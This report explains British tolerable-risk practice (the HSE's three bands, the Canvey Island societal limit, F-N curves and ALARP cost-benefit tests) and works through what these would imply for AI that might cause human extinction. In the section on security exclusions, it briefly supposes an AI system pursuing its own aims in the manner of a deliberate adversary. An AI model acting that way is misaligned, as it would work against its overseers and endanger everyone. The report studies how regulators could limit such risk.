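# Tolerable-risk limits applied to human extinction from AI: the British bands, ALARP and societal F-N lines

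## What are tolerable-risk limits, and why apply them to extinction?

A tolerable-risk limit is the highest frequency at which a regulator will let a hazardous activity kill people. Regulators apply such limits to chemical works, nuclear reactors, aircraft and flood defences. Some limits cap one person's chance of being killed in a year. Others limit how often an accident may kill a given number of people. Britain's safety regulator, for instance, has stated how often one installation may kill 50 people in a single accident. What would the same rule permit for an artificial intelligence (AI) system that might kill everyone?

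AI policy already uses some of the vocabulary of tolerable risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that 16 companies promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which severe risks from their models would be "intolerable". Under the pledge, they could express a threshold in terms of model capabilities, estimated risk, or in other ways.

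The case for borrowing the numbers as well is older. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined the heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which a few people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists had calculated upper bounds on the probability and called them reassuring. Kent objected that nobody had asked how improbable such a catastrophe must be to be acceptable, and that scientists chosen by the laboratory had in effect applied their own standards. He wanted society to agree on a limit before the experiment and to compare that limit with those already imposed on other hazards. Koessler and colleagues make a similar point about AI companies, which have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate. They also concede that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable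 and that a fixed limit rewards whoever produces a low estimate, so they would let risk limits inform decisions but not determine them.

### Risk, and what it means to tolerate it

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, set out most of the terms in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). Risk there means chance and consequence together. Everyday speech blurs the two, as when people call a steeplechaser's approach to a high fence risky because a fall would be nasty, even if it is unlikely. HSE therefore asks for the event, its probability and its severity separately, and "a one-in-a-million risk" is incomplete without the event it refers to.

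*Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) defines a hazard as the potential to do harm and a risk as the chance that the harm reaches somebody. A store of flammable liquid is a hazard however well its owner runs it. An AI model that could help someone build a biological weapon is also a hazard, but a tolerable-risk limit applies only once somebody has estimated how likely the harm is. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was.

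HSE defines tolerating a risk as "a willingness to live with a risk so as to secure certain benefits", in the confidence that somebody is controlling it properly. People keep a tolerable risk under review and reduce it further when they can, whereas they take an acceptable risk pretty much as it is. HSE adds that society may tolerate a risk that some of the people exposed to it would refuse. Society can tolerate a small enough chance of a major disaster, but HSE thought it likely that no benefit would persuade society to accept one that was certain to happen, unless the benefit was escape from something worse.

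### One person's risk and everybody's

Individual risk is the yearly probability that a particular person is killed by a given hazard. The person is usually hypothetical. HSE's assessors place somebody at a fixed distance from a plant, or give them a fixed pattern of life, and work through how often the plant might fail, what it would release, where the wind would carry it and whether the person would be indoors. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an online engineering textbook from the Dutch university, compresses all this into one product:

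individual risk = (yearly probability of the accident) × (probability that the person dies, given the accident)

If a plant has a serious accident once every 10,000 years on average, and one in ten of those accidents would kill a given neighbour, that neighbour's individual risk is 1 in 100,000 a year.

That figure is the same whether the plant has five neighbours or fifty thousand. TU Delft gives the example of a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. A thousand such cars would cause one death a century, while 10 million would cause 100 deaths a year. The public may well be outraged by the higher toll, although no single driver is in more danger.

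For disaster limits, societal risk means the risk that a single event kills many people, unlike the risk from cars, which kill people one at a time. Engineers describe it by giving the frequency of events of each size. HSE observed that people take one accident with many deaths more seriously than the same number of scattered deaths, partly because a large accident disrupts a whole district and raises questions about who was responsible. In principle, HSE would have liked to count all the harm, including deaths, ruined land, the cost of the emergency and the political shock. It admitted that nobody had agreed on how to value these things, so it used the chance that an accident kills a given number of people. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, which dealt with major chemical sites, uses a separate term, "societal concern", for public outcry and lost confidence in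 the regulator. The societal-risk limits described below count only deaths.

### How to read an F-N curve

The standard picture of societal risk is the F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people. The words "or more" are the part that readers most often miss. Take an invented plant that can have three kinds of accident:

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year | Frequency of this many deaths or more (F) | Expected deaths per year |
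|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fire | 1 | 1 in 100 (0.01) | 0.01101 | 0.01 |
| Explosion | 10 | 1 in 1,000 (0.001) | 0.00101 | 0.01 |
| Toxic cloud | 100 | 1 in 100,000 (0.00001) | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

We get F by adding the frequencies from the bottom of the table upwards, which means starting at the right-hand end of the graph. Only the toxic cloud kills 100 or more people, so F at 100 is 0.00001. The explosion and the cloud both kill ten or more, so F at 10 is 0.00101. All three accidents kill at least one person, so F at 1 is 0.01101, or roughly once in 91 years.

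The plotted curve steps down to the right. It is level at about one in a thousand from one death to ten, drops by a factor of about a hundred, then stays level until it ends at 100 deaths, because the plant has no larger accident. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the value by ten. On linear axes, the part of the curve for the toxic cloud would be hard to distinguish from zero.

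Expected deaths are each accident's probability multiplied by its death toll, summed over all the accidents: 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.021 a year, or about one death every 48 years. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, from the same textbook, states that this sum equals the area under the F-N curve (measured on ordinary axes; people misjudge it by eye on logarithmic ones). The toxic cloud contributes less than a twentieth of the total here, so a regulator who looked only at expected deaths would hardly notice it. This is one reason to draw the whole curve.

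### Limit lines

A regulator can draw a line across the same graph and require every plant's curve to stay below it. The usual form is

F = C / N^a

where C is the frequency that the line permits for accidents with one or more deaths, and a is the slope. On logarithmic axes the formula gives a straight line falling to the right, and a larger a makes it steeper.

To draw one, the regulator needs a slope and an anchor point, which is a death toll and the highest frequency it will tolerate for that toll. Suppose it decides that accidents killing ten or more people may happen at most once in 500 years. With a slope of 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so the limit for 100 or more deaths is 1 in 5,000 a year. With a slope of 2, they must be a hundred times rarer, so the limit is 1 in 50,000 a year. The invented plant, at 1 in 100,000 a year, is within both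 limits.

If houses were built around the plant's fence, the same toxic cloud, at the same frequency, would kill 1,000 people. The slope-1 line allows a frequency of 1 in 50,000 for that many deaths, so the plant would still pass. The slope-2 line allows only 1 in 5 million, so the plant would fail by a factor of 50. The two lines meet at the anchor, and above it the ratio between their limits grows in proportion to the number of deaths, from 10 at 100 deaths to 100 at 1,000 deaths and 800 million at the world's present population.

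Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines* that every point on a line with slope 1 has the same product of frequency and deaths, which is why TU Delft calls that slope risk neutral. A slope of 2 expresses disaster aversion, meaning that one event with many deaths counts as worse than the same number of deaths in separate events. The Dutch line for industrial plants has a slope of 2.

Some lines also have cut-offs, at a lowest frequency or a largest death toll. A regulator that ends its line at a certain death toll may mean to forbid anything larger, or may never have considered it. The formula alone is not enough to tell which.

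### Per year and per installation

Regulators normally set these limits per year and for one installation at a time. Some limits use other units. For example, Koessler and colleagues report that American aviation rules cap the chance of catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight-hour. But every limit has some unit of exposure, and the number means little without it.

A small annual risk adds up over time. A hazard that stays at 1 in 10,000 a year for a century has about a 1 in 100 chance of striking at some point. In the collider debate, the physicist Dar and colleagues overlooked this. They put an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth during its ten-year life, and wrote that it would therefore be safe to run it for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that the bound was consistent with a high probability of catastrophe over such a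 run. If the true risk equalled the bound throughout, that probability would be about 63 per cent.

Applying a limit to each installation is harder. HSE recognised that the combined risk from a fleet of reactors matters, and it considered a ceiling for a national programme. It still kept a limit for each plant, because nobody could know the risks of future designs, decisions would come up one at a time, and competing utilities might each make their own proposals. AI has the same difficulties, and it is also unclear what counts as an installation. The unit might be a model, a company or a data centre, and each choice yields a different total. If ten developers are each exactly at a per-installation limit, the world faces roughly ten times that risk. Ten chemical plants in ten towns endanger ten separate populations, whereas ten AI systems that could each kill everyone all endanger the same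 one.

### When the accident kills everyone

From here on, extinction means the death of every living person, so N is 8 billion. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from a tournament, the XPT, that counted any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction, but the difference is too small to see on an F-N graph. The figure of 8 billion also leaves out people not yet born, which is a bigger omission. Kent argues that their loss should count too, but conventional limit lines count only the people an accident kills, and this report follows that convention.

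In an extinction, the probability of dying, given the event, is 1 for every person on Earth. Each person's individual risk therefore equals the yearly probability of extinction, regardless of where they live, the wind direction or their habits. Because extinction can happen only once, F is also a yearly probability rather than a frequency. If extinction is the only accident a system can cause, its F-N curve is a horizontal line from one death to 8 billion, and its height equals the individual risk, although the two measures differ for ordinary plants. Limit lines slope down to the right, so the limit at N = 8 billion is the lowest and the one that binds.

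The individual and societal limits on that number remain separate, however. For an individual, an extinction risk of 1 in a million a year is roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home, by HSE's comparison, which few people worry about. Across 8 billion people, the same risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year.

Kent applied the same reasoning to the collider. A 2 in 100 million chance of death is about the risk a typical American faces from sharks each year. Spread over the 6 billion people then alive, it came to 120 expected deaths, and he thought it clear that no government would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on the question at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent's reply depends on the premise that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one,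 which de Rujula would have to reject. Someone who rejects that premise can apply the individual limit alone. Every limit line that slopes downwards takes the death toll into account, and the limit it sets at 8 billion deaths depends on where the regulator anchored the line and how steeply it falls.

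## How does the British framework sort risks into three bands?

The British societal limit is based on an accident that kills 50 people. HSE took the figure from a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames and added it to a framework it first wrote for nuclear power stations. Parts of that framework contain no numbers, and some of those parts matter more for extinction than the limits do.

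### From the Sizewell inquiry to R2P2

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the risks from nuclear power that workers and the public should have to tolerate. He thought that public opinion ought to underlie the evaluation of risk, and that people had too little information to form an opinion. HSE recalls that both this attitude and the word "tolerable" were new. Many experts believed that the figures were too uncertain and too difficult for most people, and some said openly that ordinary people only wished to believe there was no risk.

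HSE published its Tolerability document in 1988 and revised it in 1992, after Michael Barnes QC had examined it at a second inquiry, this one into a nuclear station at Hinkley Point. Under the revised text, HSE would describe the risks of nuclear power, and Parliament and the public would weigh them against the benefits and make the final decision. In 2001, *Reducing risks, protecting people* (R2P2) extended the method to all the hazards HSE regulates.

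R2P2 is still current policy. HSE says on a web page updated in June 2025 that it is moving the framework online and does not intend to change its principles. It is, however, reviewing the separate guidelines that help inspectors judge ALARP. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a stand-alone regulator since 2014, applies the same three bands to nuclear sites. Its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) is next due for review in September 2027.

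ONR states that no law requires a risk to be tolerable. The bands are a policy that helps the regulator decide where to direct its attention. The legal duty is ALARP, which applies at every level of risk, so a company whose risk falls in the lowest band must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

ONR also leaves security out of the framework. It judges security threats qualitatively because, in its view, numerical risk estimates are unsuitable for an "intelligent adversary" who plans and acts deliberately. This exclusion matters for AI because some of the feared routes to extinction involve a person misusing an AI system or a system pursuing its own aims, and both look more like an adversary than an equipment failure.

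### Three criteria for three bands

How should a regulator decide that a risk is too high? HSE sorted the answers that regulators give into three "pure" criteria.

An equity-based criterion gives everyone an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, the regulator sets a maximum risk for any individual, and an activity whose risk can't be brought below that limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the value of preventing the harm, and the regulator may give extra weight to safety. A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances.

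HSE found fault with all three criteria. Under the equity criterion, assessors tend to assume worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality, which alarms the public and wastes money. The technology criterion would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory. The utility criterion leaves out ethical objections and sets no upper limit, so a large enough benefit could justify any risk.

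The three bands combine the criteria. The figures in this table are yearly risks of death for one person:

| Band | Individual risk | Main criterion | What the regulator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Equity | Reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between the limits | Utility | Keep the risk ALARP and review it periodically |
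| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Utility | Maintain good practice; usually nothing further |

In every band, companies are also expected to follow established good practice, whatever their estimated risk. This is the main way technology-based criteria supplement the others. According to HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, a company whose risk falls in the top band must act "almost irrespective of cost".

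The band that matters most for extinction is governed by equity, and an equity limit does not depend on how many people are at risk. But HSE's diagram of the framework ranks an activity by both the individual risk and the societal concern it arouses, so an activity can be in the top band even if nobody's individual risk exceeds the limit.

### Where the individual limits came from

HSE based the limits on risks that people in Britain already faced. For workers, it looked for the highest risk that any substantial group ordinarily accepted. Despite gaps in the statistics, it settled on about 1 in 1,000 a year. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, faced a higher risk.

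HSE set the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit for workers. Workers know about the risk and have some choice, whereas people living near a plant cannot opt out, and some of them are unusually susceptible to harm. The factor of ten was a judgement. HSE then observed that the resulting limit equalled the average risk of dying in a traffic accident, which makes the limit look reasonable but was not the basis for it.

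The boundary at 1 in a million rests on the comparison with electrocution at home. In R2P2, HSE also noted that a person's chance of dying from any cause, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year, so a further 1 in a million raises it by one part in ten thousand. HSE argued too that many activities with this level of risk reduce a person's overall risk of death. Electricity kills a few people each year but saves many more by powering heating, lighting and life-support machines. A developer who expects AI to cure diseases could make the same argument, but it assumes that the population survives to benefit.

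Barnes had wanted stricter figures at Hinkley Point, with an average of 1 in 5,000 for workers at the plant and 1 in 100,000 for any member of the public. HSE rejected the worker average as a standard because an average depends on who is included, and counting more staff who never work with radiation would lower it. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the public limit for any large industrial plant, but adopted Barnes's 1 in 100,000 as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, which could broadly achieve it.

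HSE treats housing near chemical works similarly. It advises against most housing developments where the individual risk would exceed 10 in a million a year, which is also ten times stricter than the public limit. Its reason is that refusing permission for a new estate is cheap compared with making an existing one safer. By these precedents, an AI system that has not been built yet should have to meet the stricter limit.

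HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite", because they reflect the activities that are hardest to control and most industries do much better. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture and related work, and 1 in 21,000 in construction. HSE also sometimes acts on risks that are already low. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year, which is below the broadly acceptable boundary, but HSE still took enforcement action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk.

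If the public limit were the only rule, it would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year, or 800,000 expected deaths a year. HSE's reasoning rules this out. It says that an activity may pose a low risk to each person and still be unacceptable because of the total risk across everyone affected, and cites society's response to a railway disaster as evidence. HSE therefore needed a second limit, for accidents that kill many people at once.

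### The limit from Canvey Island

HSE found its precedent at Canvey Island, where it had surveyed how a major accident at the local installations might affect people nearby. The survey led to safety improvements that, by a calculation HSE reported in 1992, cut the chance of an accident capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. So the criterion began as a political decision about one place, where people already lived beside the plants.

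In 1992 HSE compared Canvey with the Thames Barrier, whose designers had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE drew a rough rule from the two cases. Where society has little choice but to accept a major risk, it will tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 chance a year and aims for 1 in 5,000. Where society has some choice, as with nuclear power, it might very reasonably demand a lower risk.

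R2P2 made this precedent a firmer criterion. If an accident at a single major industrial activity could kill 50 or more people, HSE proposes to regard the risk as intolerable when the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The frequency is the same as in 1992, but the death toll is 30 times smaller.

Part of the gap arises because the 1,500 casualties in the 1992 document were "deaths or serious injuries", as one of its tables shows, whereas R2P2 counts only deaths. An appendix to the 1992 document gives an intermediate figure of 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. This was the anchor point of a limit for ports, which a subcommittee of official advisers on dangerous substances had set using the Canvey work. An accident with 1,500 casualties might well kill 500 people, so this figure is compatible with the earlier one.

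The drop from 500 deaths to 50 is harder to explain. HSE cites the advisers' endorsement of the Canvey limit, but gives no reason for the lower number in the paragraphs that set out its criterion. The advisers' line has a slope of 1, so it would allow accidents with 50 or more deaths once in 500 years. R2P2's limit at 50 deaths is ten times stricter. If its line has the same slope, it is ten times stricter at every death toll, including 8 billion.

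HSE also described the original Canvey estimate as conservative, meaning more likely too high than too low, and warned that some estimates in the same table might overstate the risk by a factor of up to ten. If the Canvey estimate overstated the risk, ministers accepted a smaller risk than the one that became the national limit.

HSE's criterion is for a "single major industrial activity", which means something like all the plant that one company controls on one site, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. HSE warns that its societal criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A dam is much closer to a chemical works than an AI system is, in how it fails and how many people it can kill, so anyone who applies the Canvey figure to extinction is going well beyond what HSE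 endorsed.

ONR, the nuclear regulator, measures societal risk differently. It sets its target for accidents that could lead to 100 or more deaths, and it counts eventual deaths as well as immediate ones because radiation may kill people many years later.

### Guidelines that became targets

HSE intended all these numbers as guidelines for its own decisions, to be read with common sense, but industry has come to treat them as something firmer. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) report that chemical companies which set their own criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict as R2P2's. The consultants think many companies get the conversion wrong.

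The main example is layer of protection analysis, which companies often use to decide how reliable an automatic safety system must be. Some companies make the common error of reasoning that if one person may face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, then ten people may face only 1 in a million. The limit on individual risk does not change with the number of people exposed. Other companies combine an individual limit with a calculation of societal risk and get a meaningless answer.

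Another mistake is to compare the risk of a single accident with the whole limit. Stanley and colleagues point out that the tolerability criteria are maximums for all hazards combined, so each scenario can have only a share. An AI developer would make this mistake if it compared its estimate of the chance of extinction through an engineered pandemic with the full limit, leaving out the other ways its system might kill everyone.

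A plant is under-protected if its targets are too lenient, and wastes money on unnecessary equipment if they are too strict. The consultants recommend calibrating the targets properly and propose some of their own. They criticise how companies use the numbers, but do not settle whether 1 in 5,000 was the right number.

### Outcomes too extreme at any probability

R2P2 (2001) bears most directly on extinction where it criticises the utility-based criterion. HSE believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the harm is too likely, and others because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood of the risk being realised". The idea was already in the 1992 document, whose first test was whether a risk was so great, "or the outcome so unacceptable", that society must refuse it altogether.

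The death of everyone is surely too extreme an outcome, if any outcome is. Taken literally, the clause therefore sets the tolerable probability of extinction at zero, which makes a line on an F-N graph unnecessary.

That reading is open to doubt. HSE names no outcome that meets the description and no death toll at which the clause applies. It uses the clause to explain why cost-benefit analysis is not enough by itself, and does not repeat it among the criteria for the three bands.

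HSE's treatment of nuclear power also suggests that the threshold, if there is one, is very high. The 1992 document quotes a United Nations estimate that Chernobyl would cause 30,000 long-term deaths worldwide. HSE accepted that very large releases from a power reactor were possible, but it did not conclude that Britain must give up reactors. It asked designers to make large releases extremely rare. Its objective for a release much smaller than Chernobyl's was no more than one in 10 million reactor-years.

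A literal zero would be hard to apply. According to the same document, there is "no such thing as 'nil risk'". A regulator that prohibited every activity with any conceivable chance of ending humanity would have had to prohibit even the Brookhaven collider. The clause makes more sense as a refusal to let benefits offset an extreme outcome. A regulator would still have to decide how small a probability it can disregard, and HSE gives no figure.

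HSE acknowledges that comparing different kinds of harm may require weights on which nobody has agreed. Its examples are the death of a child compared with that of an elderly person, death from a dreaded cause such as cancer, and the fear of affecting future generations irreversibly. Extinction is the most extreme irreversible effect on future generations. If a regulator put it on the same scale as other accidents and counted it as 8 billion deaths, the count would leave out the loss of those generations.

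R2P2 also covers hazards whose probability is unknown. The more uncertain the likelihood, the more weight HSE gives to the consequences, particularly if they are serious or irreversible. When the uncertainty is greatest, HSE assumes that the event will happen. Koessler and colleagues, as noted earlier, consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, so extinction from AI would seem to fall near that extreme. For most hazards, assuming the event will happen means that a company should install precautions without waiting for better data, but for extinction it would come close to a prohibition, since HSE doubted that society would accept a certain catastrophe for the sake of the activity's benefits.

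### Two grounds for refusal without a number

R2P2 also describes two situations in which HSE would place an activity in the intolerable band without comparing its risk with a numerical limit.

In the first, the risks are so high and so inherently difficult to control that nobody can find reasonable measures "that one could feel confident would work in practice". The test is whether one can be confident in the controls, so a developer could not pass it with a low estimate of the probability of extinction that depended on safeguards nobody had good reason to trust.

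In the second case, the regulator cannot allay societal concern. Experts may consider the controls adequate while society as a whole does not, because most people either believe the measures will not always be followed or doubt that anyone should run the risk at all. HSE looks for this disagreement in existing democratic processes and regulatory mechanisms, so an opinion poll showing public opposition would presumably not be enough.

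HSE's examples of bans on the first ground are those on 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily, and on pottery glazes containing raw lead, which had poisoned many workers. Manufacturers had alternatives in both cases, and the Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, judged that controlling the original hazard would take disproportionate effort. On the second ground, HSE cites the ban on employing people under 18 in lead smelting, lead refining and battery manufacture, which public consultation supported. None of these hazards could cause a disaster on the scale of Canvey Island, let alone extinction. The bans show that Britain prohibits activities on these grounds, but they are weak evidence of what it would do about a technology with enormous expected benefits and no obvious substitute.

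HSE says that such cases are rare, partly because a regulator can often calm public concern by tightening control in stages, from guidance up to licensing. After four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, HSE reports, public consultation favoured a licensing scheme for adventure activities, which began in 1996. The historical risk from these activities was low, and licensing is normally for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. A government worried about AI could likewise license developers before it considered a ban. Licensing would address the second ground only if it reassured people, and the first only if the controls it required worked.

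A ban doesn't fully remove a hazard that has already spread. HSE's example is asbestos, which contractors must still remove from old buildings before demolition. A ban on an AI model would have the same limitation if thousands of people had already downloaded its weights.

The top band has exceptions too. HSE allows an intolerable activity to continue for "exceptional reasons", and accepts that emergency crews may run such risks briefly to save lives. It also says that what is tolerable may differ in peace and war, but not by how much. A government that believed it was racing a hostile power to build advanced AI could cite that statement. ONR likewise recognises that, on extremely rare occasions, national security may raise considerations that it lacks both the knowledge and the legal authority to judge.

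ONR's other exception is for plants that nobody can switch off, such as a store holding a large quantity of hazardous material. ONR will let one operate above a limit only if the operator can show that no reasonably practicable option would reduce the risk further in the short term, and it wants a clear plan for reducing the risk later. Closing an old store would not make the nuclear waste in it safe, but a developer can avoid the risk from a new model by not training it.

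## What does ALARP require when everyone is at risk?

British law requires a company to keep every risk it creates as low as reasonably practicable, whichever band the risk falls in. To apply the test, the company compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The most it must spend may be a modest sum for a chemical plant, but can exceed the size of the world economy for a system that might kill everyone.

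### A test from a coal mine

The duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to reduce risks to their workers and to other people "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE applies the same tests to that phrase as to ALARP. The courts have given little guidance on either. In the key case, Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to make the roof and sides of a mine road secure.

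Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner could leave a measure out only by showing a gross disproportion between the two, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

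The company must therefore take the measure unless it can show why it shouldn't, according to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide mainly for new HSE staff. In the guide's examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

Extinction could count as a risk in the legal sense even though it has never happened. The Court of Appeal held in 1993, in a case against the trustees of the Science Museum, that "risk" in the Act means the possibility of danger. HSE expects companies to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, but whether they must plan for an unlikely event, such as an earthquake, depends on how bad the consequences would be. A developer that has warned of extinction would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

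HSE limits what a company may count as the cost of a safety measure. The company may include what it spends on installing, running and maintaining the measure, along with any production it loses. It must subtract any savings, and it can't use the price of a deluxe version of the equipment. HSE holds rich and poor firms to the same standard, so a start-up could not argue that it was unable to afford a safeguard. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* also excludes costs that fall on anyone else, including members of the public. If the measure were to delay a useful technology, the benefits the public lost in the meantime would therefore not count as a cost.

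### Good practice before calculation

Most companies never need to do a cost-benefit calculation. HSE first asks whether they follow good practice, meaning standards it has recognised as satisfying the law for that kind of hazard. The people who established the practice have already weighed risk, cost and feasibility, so there is little point in every site doing it again. Nor can a company use cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from good practice, unless its alternative is unequivocally at least as effective. Otherwise companies could avoid inconvenient standards by commissioning favourable calculations.

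Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, lacks the established regulations and standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Developers' existing practices are no substitute, since HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may fall short of good practice. HSE also tells its inspectors not to enforce a stricter practice merely because a few firms have adopted it, so one cautious developer doesn't set the standard for the rest.

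Even so, HSE thinks ALARP can work without established practice. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* says the detailed ALARP documents are for unusual work where good practice does not yet exist, or where there is a risk of disaster. Advanced AI seems to meet both conditions. The company should follow whatever good practice it can find, then ask what more it could do and compare the risk with the sacrifice from first principles.

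For new designs, HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* recommends starting with the safest practicable option and moving to the next safest only if the first is not reasonably practicable. An AI developer who worked this way might start with a model that had no internet access, and would have to justify each step towards a more exposed one. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for AI, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, usually start from a finished model, concentrate on whether to release it, and cover little of the decisions that shaped it.

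### The formula and its two numbers

When a company does calculate, it may omit a measure only if

cost > D × (expected deaths prevented) × (value of preventing a fatality)

where D is the disproportion factor, and the costs and deaths cover the same period. Setting D at 1 gives ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *ALARP* is stricter, and the paper *ALARP—What does it really mean?* sets out to resolve the apparent conflict. Ordinary analysis recommends a safety improvement only if it is worth at least what it costs, while ALARP, as some regulators interpret it, can require one that costs substantially more than it is worth.

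Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Health and wellbeing approaches* (2026) describes the value of preventing a fatality as the value people place on small reductions in fatality risk across a population. It is not the price of a particular person's life. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed. Together they would pay £2 million and prevent one death on average, so the value of preventing a fatality is £2 million.

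That is close to a current official figure. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the average cost to individuals of a fatal workplace accident at £2,012,000 in 2025 prices, most of it the human cost rather than lost money. The onshore pipeline operators' association, UKOPA, gives a slightly higher minimum of about £2.5 million in its guide *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), which adjusts the £1 million that HSE used in 2001 for inflation.

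*Fatal flaws in UK Government's price of a life* (2019) reports that Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at the University of Bristol, thinks the official method is invalid and considerably underestimates the value of a life. The examples below use £2 million as that value, so if Thomas is right, ALARP requires more than they suggest.

D is harder to determine. HSE has no algorithm for it, and the courts have not provided one. The rules of thumb, which date from HSE's evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. According to the checklist, a factor above 10 is unlikely, and UKOPA recommends 10 for operators that have not already set their own. HSE also believes the judgement should reflect societal risk, so disaster aversion can enter ALARP through D. However, these rules of thumb leave little room for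 it, and HSE plainly did not have extinction in mind.

The sums can be small, as in HSE's worked example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283 at 2003 values. With a disproportion factor (D) of 10, it might be reasonable to make the company spend up to about £93,000.

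### Eight billion people in the formula

If a safeguard cuts the yearly probability of extinction by 1 in a million, it prevents 8,000 expected deaths a year. At £2 million per death prevented, that benefit is worth £16 billion a year. With a disproportion factor (D) of 10, the developer must adopt the safeguard unless it costs more than £160 billion a year.

| Cut in yearly extinction probability | Expected deaths prevented per year | Value per year | Cost threshold at D = 10 | Value per living person, before D |
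|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 8 | £16 million | £160 million | 0.2p |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | £16 billion | £160 billion | £2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | £1.6 trillion | £16 trillion | £200 |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | £160 trillion | £1,600 trillion | £20,000 |

The thresholds are the most a developer might have to spend. If a £10 million safeguard achieves the same reduction, the developer pays only £10 million.

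The threshold also depends on whose deaths count. HSE's checklist includes workers, the public and "the wider community", but doesn't say where that community ends. If a British regulator counted only the roughly 70 million people in Britain, a 1 in a million cut in risk would prevent 70 expected deaths and the threshold would fall to £1.4 billion a year, which is still a lot of money for a reduction too small to observe.

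Uncertainty raises the threshold again. HSE wants a company's conclusion to survive errors in its inputs. If an input could be wrong by a factor of three, a company whose costs are less than three times the threshold has not made a compelling case. Estimates of extinction risk could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A developer might think that a safeguard cuts the risk by 1 in a billion but be unable to rule out 1 in a million. Its best estimate gives a threshold of £160 million a year, but to reject the safeguard with any confidence, the developer would have to show a cost above £160 billion a year.

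### Why the value fails for large risks

The bottom row of the table can't be right as a spending rule. It implies that a cut in risk of one percentage point is worth £160 trillion a year before any disproportion factor, but the world produces only roughly £90 trillion a year.

The problem comes from the size of the risk to each person, not the number of people at risk. In the row for 1 in a million, £16 billion comes to £2 for each person alive, and a British household makes trade-offs of that size whenever it pays for a safer car. The bottom row comes to £20,000 for each person every year, which is more than the average income in the world.

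The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) explains that the value of preventing a fatality measures what society would give for a small change in the probability of a death. It is a poor guide to what people would pay to avoid a large risk. Someone who would pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death does not have £2 million to avoid certain death. As the payments grow, people have to give up necessities instead of luxuries, so each further pound is a bigger sacrifice. The £2 million also reflects British incomes, and most of the world's 8 billion people have much less to give up.

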